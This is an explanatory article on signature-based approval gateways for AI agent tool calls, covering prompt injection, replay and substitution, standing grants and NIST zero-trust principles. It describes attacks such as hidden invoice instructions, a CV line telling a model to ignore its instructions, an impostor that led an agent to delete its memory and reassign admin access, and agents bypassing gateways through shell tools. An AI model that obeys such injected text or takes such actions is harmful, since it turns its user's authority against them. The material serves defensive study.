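# Zero-trust approval of AI agent tool calls, and whether it can be forged without the user's key

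## Agents, tool calls and signatures: the background

An AI agent consists of a language model, its memory, the software that lets it call tools, and the machine it runs on. Agents answer email, move money, delete files and sign software releases with their user's access rights, so an attacker who gains control of an agent also gains those rights. Many products therefore pause the agent before a consequential step and ask a person to approve it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey that found some form of runtime approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems.

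Under zero-trust approval, a gateway outside the agent's control refuses every privileged action unless it comes with a fresh digital signature from the user. A privileged action is a tool call that the rules allow only with the user's approval. The name comes from zero-trust architecture, an approach to network security in which no request is trusted just because of where it comes from. If the scheme works, an attacker who controls the agent but doesn't have the user's signing key cannot authorise any new privileged action.

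### From a message to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a known supplier 200 dollars. The agent's runtime, the program around the model, sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The model returns text, part of which is in a fixed format that the runtime recognises as a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to act on something outside the agent, such as a mail server or a bank. A simplified call for this payment might look like this.

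```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": { "payee": "supplier", "amount": 200, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

The runtime passes the call to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a result. The runtime adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. Kodathala (2026) calls the tool call "the point at which text becomes action" in *aiAuthZ*, a paper on an earlier gateway by the same first author. Some calls only read data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) includes these too, because fetching a private file also needs permission, even if the consequences are usually smaller than those of a payment.

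The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents discover a server's tools and call them in a common format. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits when the July 2026 version came out.

The user who made the request, the model that produced the call, the runtime that holds the bank credentials and the bank may all be separate. The bank receives a well-formed call and a valid credential, but neither contains evidence that the user asked for this payment.

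### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker can exploit that gap without breaking into anything. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a recruitment example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). A company uses a model to score CVs against its requirements, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

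His title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which input to a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the input from becoming a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no built-in division between instructions and data. Training models to give priority to genuine instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks on them less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent them.

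Models differ widely in how often they refuse attacks. Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios drawn from real agent incidents. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Choosing a model that refuses more attacks helps, but a refusal rate is a poor reason to trust an agent with a bank account, because an attacker can try again with different wording.

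Attackers already target payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for around $88,000 that another company, Sublime Security, observed in October 2026. The invoices looked like ordinary fraud to a human reader, typically a financial controller, but the emails also contained an instruction for email agents, written in white one-pixel type and in invisible Unicode characters.

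The underlying weakness is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

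Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using. An agent is in much the same position when it holds its user's bank access while processing a stranger's invoice, so Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy.

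Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so nobody can transfer that right to another file by changing a name. A signature on a specific payment, including its payee and amount, uses a similar idea.

In the example, the attacker wants 2,000 dollars to go to a different account. The tool call that would do this differs from the genuine one in two arguments. A hidden line in the supplier's invoice might be enough to make the agent issue it, but a serious defence must also account for stronger attacks. Kodathala and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses every tool call the agent makes and every word it writes to the user.

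### Why a "yes" in the chat proves little

The most obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. The protocol leaves the form of the prompt to each application. It also lets a server interrupt a call to request more input from the user. The software on the agent's side then resends the call with the answer in a field that can contain the word "accept", but nothing in that field shows that a person supplied the answer.

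*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from February 2026 that illustrates how weak the evidence in a chat can be. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines and had their own email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. They talked to people on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris.

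A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred such requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Ash detected the mismatch between the new name and the account's user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes.

The researcher, still using the name "Chris", then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. Ash accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership and began to comply with a request to shut down the system. On further instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

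This is one success against one agent in a study designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work. In the first channel the agent had a fixed identifier to compare, but in the second it relied on a label that anyone can set. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord but not necessarily elsewhere, and it would not help if the attacker had taken over the owner's account. In another case from the study, two agents distrusted a suspicious email and then sought confirmation from the Discord account that might have been compromised.

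The researcher who posed as Chris was outside the agent and had to persuade it, but an attacker who controls the agent does not have to persuade anyone. The agent can ask the user "Pay 200 dollars to the supplier?", receive an honest "yes", and send a call for 2,000 dollars to the other account. It can also skip the question and report that the user agreed. An agent's reach is everything that it can read, write or answer when fully compromised. The chat is within that reach, so the attacker can write any approval that consists of words in the chat. A useful approval therefore has to contain something that the agent cannot produce.

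### What the cryptographic tools prove

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing the amount in a payment order from 200 to 2,000 gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has the correct hash from a trustworthy source can therefore check that a payment order is unaltered. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker can easily compute one for a fraudulent order, and a hash alone doesn't prove who wrote the order.

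A **message authentication code** (MAC) adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. HMAC, a common type, computes the tag with a hash function. A correct tag proves that someone with the key produced it for exactly this message, but it cannot prove which side did, because both hold the same key.

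This matters when a user denies having approved a payment. A MAC that the user shares with the gateway cannot prove to an outsider who approved the payment, because the gateway could have computed the tag too. A thief who copies the gateway's key can also produce approvals. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* uses such shared keys. Each user message carries an HMAC, which Kodathala calls a signature, although it is a MAC as defined here. In the later paper, Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that that system's receipts give no proof to third parties.

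A **digital signature** uses a key pair instead of a shared key. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. The user keeps the private key, which is the "user's key" in the schemes discussed here. The gateway needs only the public key, so an attacker who reads everything on the gateway learns nothing that helps to sign. A valid signature proves that the private key signed exactly these data, and a bank, an auditor or a court can check it without trusting the gateway. It does not prove that the key's owner read the data or wanted the payment, or that the signature is new, since a copy is as valid as the original.

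A **nonce** is a random value used only once, which lets the gateway detect a copied approval. If the user's signature covered only "200 dollars to the supplier", an attacker could keep the signed approval and submit it again every day. Including a nonce in the signed data makes each approval unique, and the gateway can refuse any nonce it has already accepted. The nonce doesn't need to be secret. It can't authenticate the sender by itself, and it is useful only because the signature (or the MAC) covers it.

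**Passkeys** let ordinary users sign things without managing private keys by hand. A passkey is a signing key that the user's device holds and uses only after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. Under the Web Authentication standard (WebAuthn), a service sends the device a piece of data called a challenge. The device signs its own status data together with a hash that covers the challenge and the website's address. The signature is valid only for the service with which the user registered the passkey, and someone who has watched earlier logins cannot make a new one. In Agent Step-Up, the approval gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the challenge depends on the exact action awaiting approval, so the same touch that would normally log a user in can sign an action such as a payment.

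A valid passkey signature proves that the key on the user's device signed the challenge, but not what the user saw. The passkey doesn't display the challenge, so the user relies on the page to show what they are approving. If a compromised agent controls that page, the user may read "200 dollars to the supplier", touch the sensor, and sign a payment of 2,000 dollars to the attacker's account.

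## What the property requires, and of which actions

Zero-trust approval sets one condition on every privileged action. If the gateway runs the action, then the user's key signed exactly that action, for this one request, and nothing else has run on the same signature. Let *a* stand for the complete action, including the payee, the amount and all other arguments, and let *n* stand for the nonce of this request. The condition is then:

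run(*a*, *n*) ⇒ the user's key signed (*a*, *n*) earlier, and no other run uses *n*.

An attacker could in theory guess a valid signature, so Kodathala and colleagues require only that the chance of an exception be negligible for any attacker with realistic computing power.

The condition requires a signature for a privileged action to run, but it doesn't guarantee that a signed action will run. An attacker could stop a signed payment by cutting the connection, for example, and a gateway that refused every action would still satisfy the condition. The condition also doesn't cover actions that the rules allow without approval, so its value depends on which actions count as privileged.

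### What the attacker has and lacks

The attacker controls everything the agent can reach, including any credentials stored on its machine. The attacker can also open many sessions, retry at will and act when no user has asked for anything.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which lets an agent use a secret, such as a bank credential, without holding it. The paper assumes the attacker also controls the network and can read, change, drop, repeat and reorder messages. Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker sees every signature the user's device makes, and so has every past approval.

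The attacker may ask the user to sign the fraudulent payment. Yu and colleagues allow for this by letting the attacker submit any operation to the user, who approves or refuses it. If the user approves the payment, the property still holds, because the payment was signed with the user's key.

The attacker does not have the user's key. It also does not control the user's device or the gateway, including the gateway's rules, record of used approvals and credentials for carrying out actions.

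### Forgery, replay and substitution

Suppose again that the user wants to pay a supplier 200 dollars and the attacker wants 2,000 dollars to go to another account.

In a forgery, the attacker produces an approval for the 2,000-dollar payment and the gateway accepts it, although the user's key never signed it. In a replay, the user signs one payment of 200 dollars, and the attacker submits that approval a second time or in another session. The supplier gets 400 dollars, so replay is most useful to an attacker who is also the payee. In a substitution, the attacker uses the genuine 200-dollar approval to run the 2,000-dollar payment.

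Yu and colleagues state three requirements, one for each of these attacks. Every execution must trace back to an authorisation by the user, which rules out forgery. The authorisation must cover the operation that actually runs, which rules out substitution. The executions must stay within the bounds the user authorised, which rules out replay.

An attacker could also hold back a signed payment and use it for the first time a month later, when the user may already have paid the supplier some other way. A record of used approvals would not catch this, because the payment has not run before, so the gateway also needs an expiry time.

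### What other safeguards establish

Several other safeguards involve keys, signatures or permissions, and it is easy to mistake them for this property.

A bank could require the agent to identify itself with a key of its own. If a hidden line in an invoice then makes the agent request 2,000 dollars, the identification is still correct, because the request did come from this agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat authentication as necessary but insufficient. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design, not yet built, in which each request carries one flag for whether the agent is within the limits its user set and a separate flag for whether a person approved this specific action. The approval flag comes with a signature over that request's data, made with the user's own passkey.

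A delegation token shows that the user has given the agent some authority, such as the right to make payments for a day. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this grant from an approval, which it defines as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. A token for payments of up to 5,000 dollars would cover both the real payment and the fraudulent one.

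A policy can allow a call that the user never asked for. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to 10,000 dollars each. That permission can stay in force after the authorisation for a particular order has gone stale, for instance because someone withdrew the approval behind it.

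Policies stop many attacks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) comes with a test that sends the same unauthorised payout through an agent framework with and without a check of its arguments against an outside policy. The check blocks the payout, which otherwise reaches a mock payment service and runs. Similarly, a list of known payees would stop 2,000 dollars from going to a stranger's account, but it would not stop an extra 200 dollars from going to the supplier, because the policy allows that payment.

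Software publishers also sign their tools, but the signature covers the program that makes the payment, not the payment itself. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) show that a valid signature guarantees little about a tool's behaviour. They built a validly signed text-recognition tool with a hidden routine that kept documents from earlier calls and added them to its next permitted request. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which servers a tool may contact, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server in every trial when its kernel-level controls were on. It missed the hidden routine in every trial of all seven configurations, because the data went to a server that the tool was allowed to use. A signed payment tool could likewise work normally and send the 2,000 dollars as the compromised agent asked.

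Consent is also different from a signature, and either can exist without the other. If a user says "yes" to a truthful question in the chat, they have consented, but the gateway has no signature. The user can also sign the 2,000-dollar payment without reading it, and the payment runs without their having consented to it. Yu and colleagues list this among their protocol's limits. The protocol carries out a dangerous operation if the device displays it correctly and the user approves it.

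### How much one signature covers

A user can sign once for a whole session, once for each message to the agent, or once for each action. A user can also sign a standing grant, which sets limits for several later actions. The table shows what happens under each choice when a hidden instruction changes the 200-dollar payment into a 2,000-dollar payment to another account.

| The user signs | What the signature covers | What happens to the 2,000-dollar payment |
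|---|---|---|
| once per session | the session | It runs. |
| each message | the sender and the text of the message | It runs if the policy lets this user pay that account. |
| each action | the payee, the amount and all other arguments | The gateway refuses it until the user signs it. |
| a standing grant | limits on later actions | It runs only if it fits the limits. |

Signing once per session is the most convenient choice and the weakest. The user touches the passkey in the morning, and that one touch authorizes everything the agent requests for the rest of the day. Kodathala and colleagues compared this design with others. In their scripted attacks on it, changing the arguments after approval and reusing an old approval both succeeded every time.

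### Signing each message: aiAuthZ

Kodathala's aiAuthZ authenticates each user message. The user's software computes an authentication tag over the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message text, a nonce and the time. A gateway, running on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, checks the tag. It also rejects reused nonces and, by default, messages more than 300 seconds old.

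The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Each later verified message becomes the "active message" for a limited time. Each tool call the agent makes must include the active message's identifier. The gateway looks up who sent that message and checks the call against a policy in three steps: whether the sender's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable (for example, whether the recipient is on a list), and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit.

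The authority for a call therefore comes from the latest verified message, not from anything the user signed about that call. In the payment example, the user writes "Pay the supplier 200 dollars". The agent reads the invoice, requests a payment of 2,000 dollars to another account and attaches the identifier of the genuine message. The gateway finds a verified user with the right to make payments. It doesn't compare the text of the message with the call, so only the policy on payees or amounts can stop the payment.

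Kodathala's headline result needs some care for the same reason. In his test of 15 models, the gateway blocked every dangerous call they issued over five runs of each scenario, so residual attack success was 0% for all of them. But the caller was never the owner, and the policy denied non-owners the kind of tool that each scenario needed. As Kodathala acknowledges, it follows immediately that such a policy blocks the calls. The figure does show that protection no longer varies with the choice of model.

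In a separate comparison on nine incidents reconstructed from the *Agents of Chaos* study, the full design, which also checks message tags, blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. The other five involved impostors using tools that the real owner was entitled to use, so a rule about tools alone must either allow the impostor's calls or block the owner's. The researcher who changed their display name to "Chris" would have failed against the full design, because a display name doesn't produce a valid tag.

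Kodathala also tested the gateway on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary user tasks with injected instructions. He used two models and 20 task-injection pairs per condition. Neither model completed an attack even without a defence, but under attack they issued seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The gateway blocked all seven. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

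The message tags played no part in those seven blocks, because the injection and the user shared one identity. The list of known payees caused the blocks, as it would have in any gateway with the same list. Kodathala says in his threat model that identity binding does not by itself constrain an injection that acts within the active user's own authority. This limit applies to a user whose agent reads a poisoned invoice.

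The blocked legitimate payment illustrates an advantage of signing each action. A fixed list must either allow or forbid every new payee, and either choice is sometimes wrong. Agent Step-Up can instead require the user's signature for a first-time recipient. The user then approves a legitimate payment with one touch, while the attacker can't produce the signature needed for theirs.

### Standing grants and execution budgets

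Requiring a separate signature for each step is impractical for some tasks. If an agent checks an inbox every few minutes, its user would have to touch a sensor all day to approve each check.

In SUDP, a component called the custodian holds the secret and does the gateway's job. The user signs a description of an operation, which includes an expiry time and an execution budget, the number of times the custodian may carry out the operation. Any budget above one lets a single signature cover several actions. The user can also set no limit, so that the grant lasts until it expires. Yu and colleagues use the term "standing grant" only for this unlimited setting, which they compare to a multiple-entry visa.

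The user's signature covers the budget, so an agent that changes a five to a fifty invalidates the signature. Yu and colleagues show that their three requirements hold for every budget, and they leave the choice of budget to each deployment. They call approval for each request "the narrowest policy setting rather than a protocol obligation". They expect a broad standing grant for the key an agent uses to pay its own model provider, since those calls are frequent and all alike.

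Standing grants loosen the condition at the start of this section. A privileged action runs only if the user's key signed either that action or a set of limits that the action satisfies, and the budget had not run out. An action can then legitimately run twice on one signature, and replay means exceeding the budget.

How much an attacker can gain depends on what the grant leaves open. Suppose the user signs a grant for five payments of up to 200 dollars each to a supplier before Friday. An attacker who controls the agent can send the supplier 1,000 dollars, which the user can probably recover. If the grant leaves the payee open, the attacker can take the 1,000 dollars instead. Agent Step-Up prevents this by fixing every argument at its approved value unless the grant explicitly lets it vary within a limit. Amounts can vary up to a cap and free text up to a maximum length, but recipients,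 accounts, file paths and web addresses can't vary at all. Each grant also has a limited number of uses, a total cap and an expiry time, and applies to one tool in one session.

SUDP also lets a user approve an ordered list of operations with one signature, such as payments for the 30 invoices due at the end of the month. The signature covers the exact details of each operation, provided that the user's device displays the whole list.

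### For and against a signature every time

The case for signing every action is that the user never has to predict what the agent will need. A grant requires that prediction, and an attacker can exploit anything it allows beyond what the agent needs. Signing each action also limits the harm from a mistake, because a careless touch approves a single payment rather than every later use of a grant.

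Kodathala and colleagues measured this effect with simulated approvers. The attack was an attempt to extend an "allow similar" grant to a new recipient. For a simulated user who approves without reading 30% of the time, offering grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%. For one who reads the main fields but sometimes misses a difference, grants reduced it from 20% to zero. Because the error rates are assumed, these results indicate the direction of the effect but don't estimate its size for real people.

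Computing time is too short to matter in deciding whether to require the user's approval. In a benchmark with a software stand-in for the passkey, Yu and colleagues measured 1.21 milliseconds for a complete call through SUDP. The user's availability and attention are more limited. An agent that works overnight stops at its first privileged action and waits until morning for the user to touch the passkey. Frequent requests also make users less attentive, and a signature is still valid if a tired user gives it by reflex.

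On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, agents using the designs that tie each approval to an action had to ask for approval an average of 0.75 times per task, and between 0.3 and 1.6 times depending on the type of task. That seems bearable for someone who gives an agent a few tasks a day, but perhaps not for someone who runs dozens of agents at once.

Rules set in advance don't necessarily relieve the user of later decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which people wrote standing rules for an agent. For most rules they chose "ask", which left the decision for later. When the agent did ask, they approved many actions that lay outside their original request. People evidently wanted to decide case by case but did so badly, so the study doesn't clearly favor either standing rules or case-by-case approval.

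Standing grants can become a problem because circumstances change after the user signs them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems did. If a user can't withdraw a grant, it should be short-lived and narrow in scope.

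The two approaches combine well. In Ganesan's design, the user signs a "mandate" that lists the services and actions open to the agent, sets an expiry date and names the actions that need fresh approval. Routine calls run on the mandate alone. For an action such as publishing a software package, the user's phone shows a summary and the user signs that one action with a passkey. This reserves fresh signatures for actions where a mistake would be serious and which are rare enough for the user to pay attention. Choosing which actions need fresh approval is therefore a security decision.

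### Which actions count as privileged

Yu and colleagues require authorisation only for calls that would use a credential the user has enrolled. A payment needs authorisation, for example, but a public web search does not. This criterion is clear and easy to check, but it does not take a call's consequences into account. Reading a local file needs no authorisation, and by the same logic neither would deleting one, if no enrolled credential is involved.

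Agent Step-Up instead bases approval on an action's consequences. Its policy can require a signature for a first-time recipient, an amount above a threshold or a destructive action, and always requires one for tools whose arguments it has no description of. An attacker can stay below a threshold by splitting a payment. If payments below 500 dollars need no approval, the attacker can move 2,000 dollars in five payments of 400. In the scripted tests, splitting always succeeded when the policy had no overall limit and never succeeded when the gateway also added up recent actions. The default limit is five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, not counting reads, and no standing grant can override it.

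*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing that asks for the user's approval with yes-or-no prompts rather than signatures. Its agents can read logs and documentation freely and write within the user's project, but they must ask before changing anything outside it. Submitting a workflow to the computing system always requires confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for ordinary commands.

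Whatever rule decides which actions need approval, the user's key does not protect the actions it exempts. In the tests of Agent Step-Up, a compromised agent wrote a false entry to memory and claimed that the user had asked for it. The policy allowed such writes without approval, so the attack succeeded under every design, including the one with passkey signatures.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

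The gateway can require a signature only for calls that pass through it. Saltzer and Schroeder made this a general principle of computer security in 1975 and called it complete mediation. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

Agents can often act without going through the approval gateway. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to aiAuthZ and left their built-in tools for files, web access and shell commands switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway. In the payment example, an agent with a shell and a copy of the bank credential can contact the bank directly. The attacker then doesn't need forgery, replay or substitution, because nobody asks for an approval.

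Popular software for building agents doesn't close these routes by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the default paths from model to tool in LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them left the developer to decide whether a call is authorised.

Kodathala offers three remedies of increasing strength. A checking program scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if the agent's built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. A locked-down installation puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. In the strongest arrangement, only the gateway holds the credentials. The agent refers to the bank credential by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real one after authorising the call, so a request sent directly to the bank fails. Withholding credentials doesn't prevent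 actions that need none, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine, so the network and file restrictions still matter. All three remedies depend on whoever installs the system, and the gateway can't enforce them by itself.

It is also hard to know whether mediation is complete. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system kernel that checks agents' tool calls before they take effect. An earlier version of the paper claimed the kernel covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. The author later rebuilt the test, counted 59 paths, found the kernel checked 43, and withdrew the claim. Mediation was complete for the MCP tools and the functions the host offers to agents, but the author disclosed six open paths through lower-level system calls.

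## How the rule relates to zero-trust architecture

Zero-trust architecture was a response to a weakness in company networks. Companies used to put a firewall around the network and let people who had logged in from inside use much of it. An attacker who got past the firewall could then move from machine to machine without being checked again.

The standard reference on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It traces the idea to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of a perimeter, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of trust based on network location. John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester, named the approach in a 2010 report, *No More Chewy Centers*, whose title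 compares a company network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle. Google put similar ideas into practice in its BeyondCorp system, which Ward and Beyer described in 2014. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) credits BeyondCorp with establishing an identity for each device.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner assumes is compromised. Least privilege means giving each requester only the access its task needs.

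### Decision points, enforcement points and the gateway

In NIST's architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which applies the organisation's rules, and a policy administrator, which then signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The requester communicates only with the enforcement point, because the decision components use a separate channel.

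An approval gateway is both a decision point and an enforcement point, roles that NIST allows one machine to combine. When the agent submits the 200-dollar payment, the gateway acts as the decision point by looking up whether the payment needs approval and checking the user's signature. It then acts as the enforcement point by either using the bank credential to make the payment or refusing to make it.

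NIST also allows an organisation to put part of the enforcement point on the requester's own machine, as an ordinary program that forwards requests. This is unsafe for an AI agent if the check depends on that program, because the agent has access to everything on its machine. The part that checks signatures has to sit in front of the bank or the mail server instead. Rose and colleagues also want resources to be reachable only through an enforcement point, which is the principle of complete mediation.

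"Zero Trust Architecture" (NIST SP 800-207) illustrates implicit trust with an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew in the terminal, where everyone is considered trusted. The area past the last check is the "implicit trust zone", and a zero-trust design makes it as small as possible by moving the check closer to the resource. If a user signs once per session, the zone includes everything the agent does for the rest of the session, whereas signing each action limits the zone to that action, such as a single payment.

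### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets of zero trust, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The signature rule implements some of them, goes further than one, and has no effect on others.

| NIST's tenet | What the signature rule does |
|---|---|
| 1. Treat all data sources and computing services as resources. | It protects only resources that privileged actions affect. |
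| 2. Secure all communication, whatever its network location. | It gives a call no credit for coming from inside the network, but it doesn't encrypt traffic. |
| 3. Grant access per session, with the least privilege the task needs. | It tightens "per session" to "per action". |
| 4. Decide access by a dynamic policy that considers the requester, its software and its device. | It adds one condition and leaves the rest to the gateway's policy. |
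| 5. Monitor the integrity and security of all devices. | Nothing. |
| 6. Enforce authentication and authorisation strictly before access, and keep re-evaluating trust. | It enforces a check before each privileged action, but doesn't evaluate anything between actions. |
| 7. Collect information about devices, networks and requests, and use it to improve security. | Nothing directly, although signed approvals are useful records. |

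The third tenet is looser than the phrase "per-request" in NIST's definition might suggest. The organisation must evaluate a requester before granting access, but Rose and colleagues allow this to have happened "sometime recently" rather than directly before the transaction. Access to one resource doesn't automatically extend to another, so permission to read email doesn't let an agent make payments. Within a session with the payment service, however, a morning evaluation could still cover an afternoon payment. The signature rule requires new evidence from the user for each payment.

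The fourth tenet doesn't specify how the policy engine should weigh its inputs. Rose and colleagues distinguish engines that require a request to meet every criterion from engines that compute a score. A score might combine the requester's identity, the state of its machine, the time of day and recent reports of attacks. A hijacked agent can score well on all of these because it runs on its usual machine and logs in with its usual account. The user's signature is a fixed criterion, so the engine refuses any request without it, whatever the score.

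Rose and colleagues also recommend judging each request against the requester's recent history. Their example is an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine that evaluates each request separately may miss this because each request is within the employee's role. Signature checks can miss it too if reading a record needs no approval. Agent Step-Up's limit on recent actions and spending is a partial remedy, but it is part of the gateway's policy and doesn't count reads.

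The rule doesn't cover device health or monitoring. A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent's machine has malware. The rule also doesn't divide up the network. NIST describes micro-segmentation, which puts small groups of resources behind their own gateways, as one way to build a zero-trust system. An approval gateway needs some restriction of this kind around it, or the agent can bypass it and contact the bank directly.

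**NIST's architecture does not require a user's signature on each action.** The requester in its model may be a person, an application or another non-human entity, and the policy engine can grant a request without human involvement. Rose and colleagues warn that continually asking people to reauthenticate when they are behaving normally makes a system hard to use. A company could follow all seven tenets and still let an agent pay invoices without anyone's approval. The tenets apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, not to anonymous or consumer-facing services, so a private person with a shopping agent is largely outside their scope.

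### Why authenticating the agent is not enough

In 2023 NIST extended its zero-trust architecture to cloud applications in Special Publication 800-207A. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the extension as emphasising the identity of each running program and fine-grained control over which services may call each other. Several agent platforms now apply the same approach to agents.

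Agyn, an open-source platform from a company of the same name, is a good example. When a user's message arrives, Agyn starts a separate copy of the agent for that user and task and gives it an X.509 certificate, a signed file that ties a public key to an identity. The certificate identifies the agent as soon as it opens a connection. The platform's gateway passes this identity to every downstream service, and access policies let the agent reach only the services it needs. By default, Agyn stops the agent and deletes its network identity after five minutes of inactivity.

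Agyn also keeps credentials away from the model. Each tool server runs in its own container, with separate files and processes. The platform puts a credential only into the container that needs it, so a hijacked agent can't read the bank credential and send it to an attacker.

But the agent can still ask the payment tool to use that credential, and its certificate is as genuine for the 2,000-dollar payment as for the real one. Benkovich and Valkov don't describe having the user sign individual actions, which would distinguish the two payments. Their evaluation compares their platform's features with those of four others, which supports their claim that it combines more protections but doesn't measure resistance to attack.

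Li and colleagues call an agent in this position a "hijacked authorized agent". Authentication keeps out impostors, and authorisation stops agents that exceed their permissions, but a hijacked agent uses its user's real credentials and stays within its permissions.

On the shared computing clusters that scientists use for large calculations, an attacker can hide instructions in the header of an astronomical image file, or in a temporary directory on a machine running two users' jobs at once. The agent of a scientist who works on three projects can usually read the data of all three, and it can send that data out inside its normal encrypted requests to the company that runs its language model. Network monitors are configured to allow those requests, so the leak looks like permitted traffic.

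A system called AEGIS checks the agent's actions as well as its identity. It works in four steps.

1. Before a job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of permitted behaviour, covering files, network addresses, tools, computing resources and the movement of data between projects. A user can write it, or adapt a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description.
2. A program on each machine records the agent's system calls, the requests through which software opens files, makes network connections and starts other programs. Once a second, by default, it sends a signed report to a central verifier.
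3. The verifier compares the report with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, to catch cases in which one agent leaves data in a shared file for another to pick up.
4. If it finds a violation, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials, depending on severity.

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each on the working system, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The median time to detection was about half a second, largely because the researchers launched the attacks halfway through a one-second reporting interval. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. On recordings of the same kinds of attack, three simpler defences each detected two out of four, and a fourth, which looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately, detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms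 on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total.

These are small numbers, and the researchers designed both the attacks and the checks. When they switched off any one of four specialised checks, only the matching attack got through. The results show that AEGIS catches the attacks it was built for, but are weak evidence about attacks nobody anticipated.

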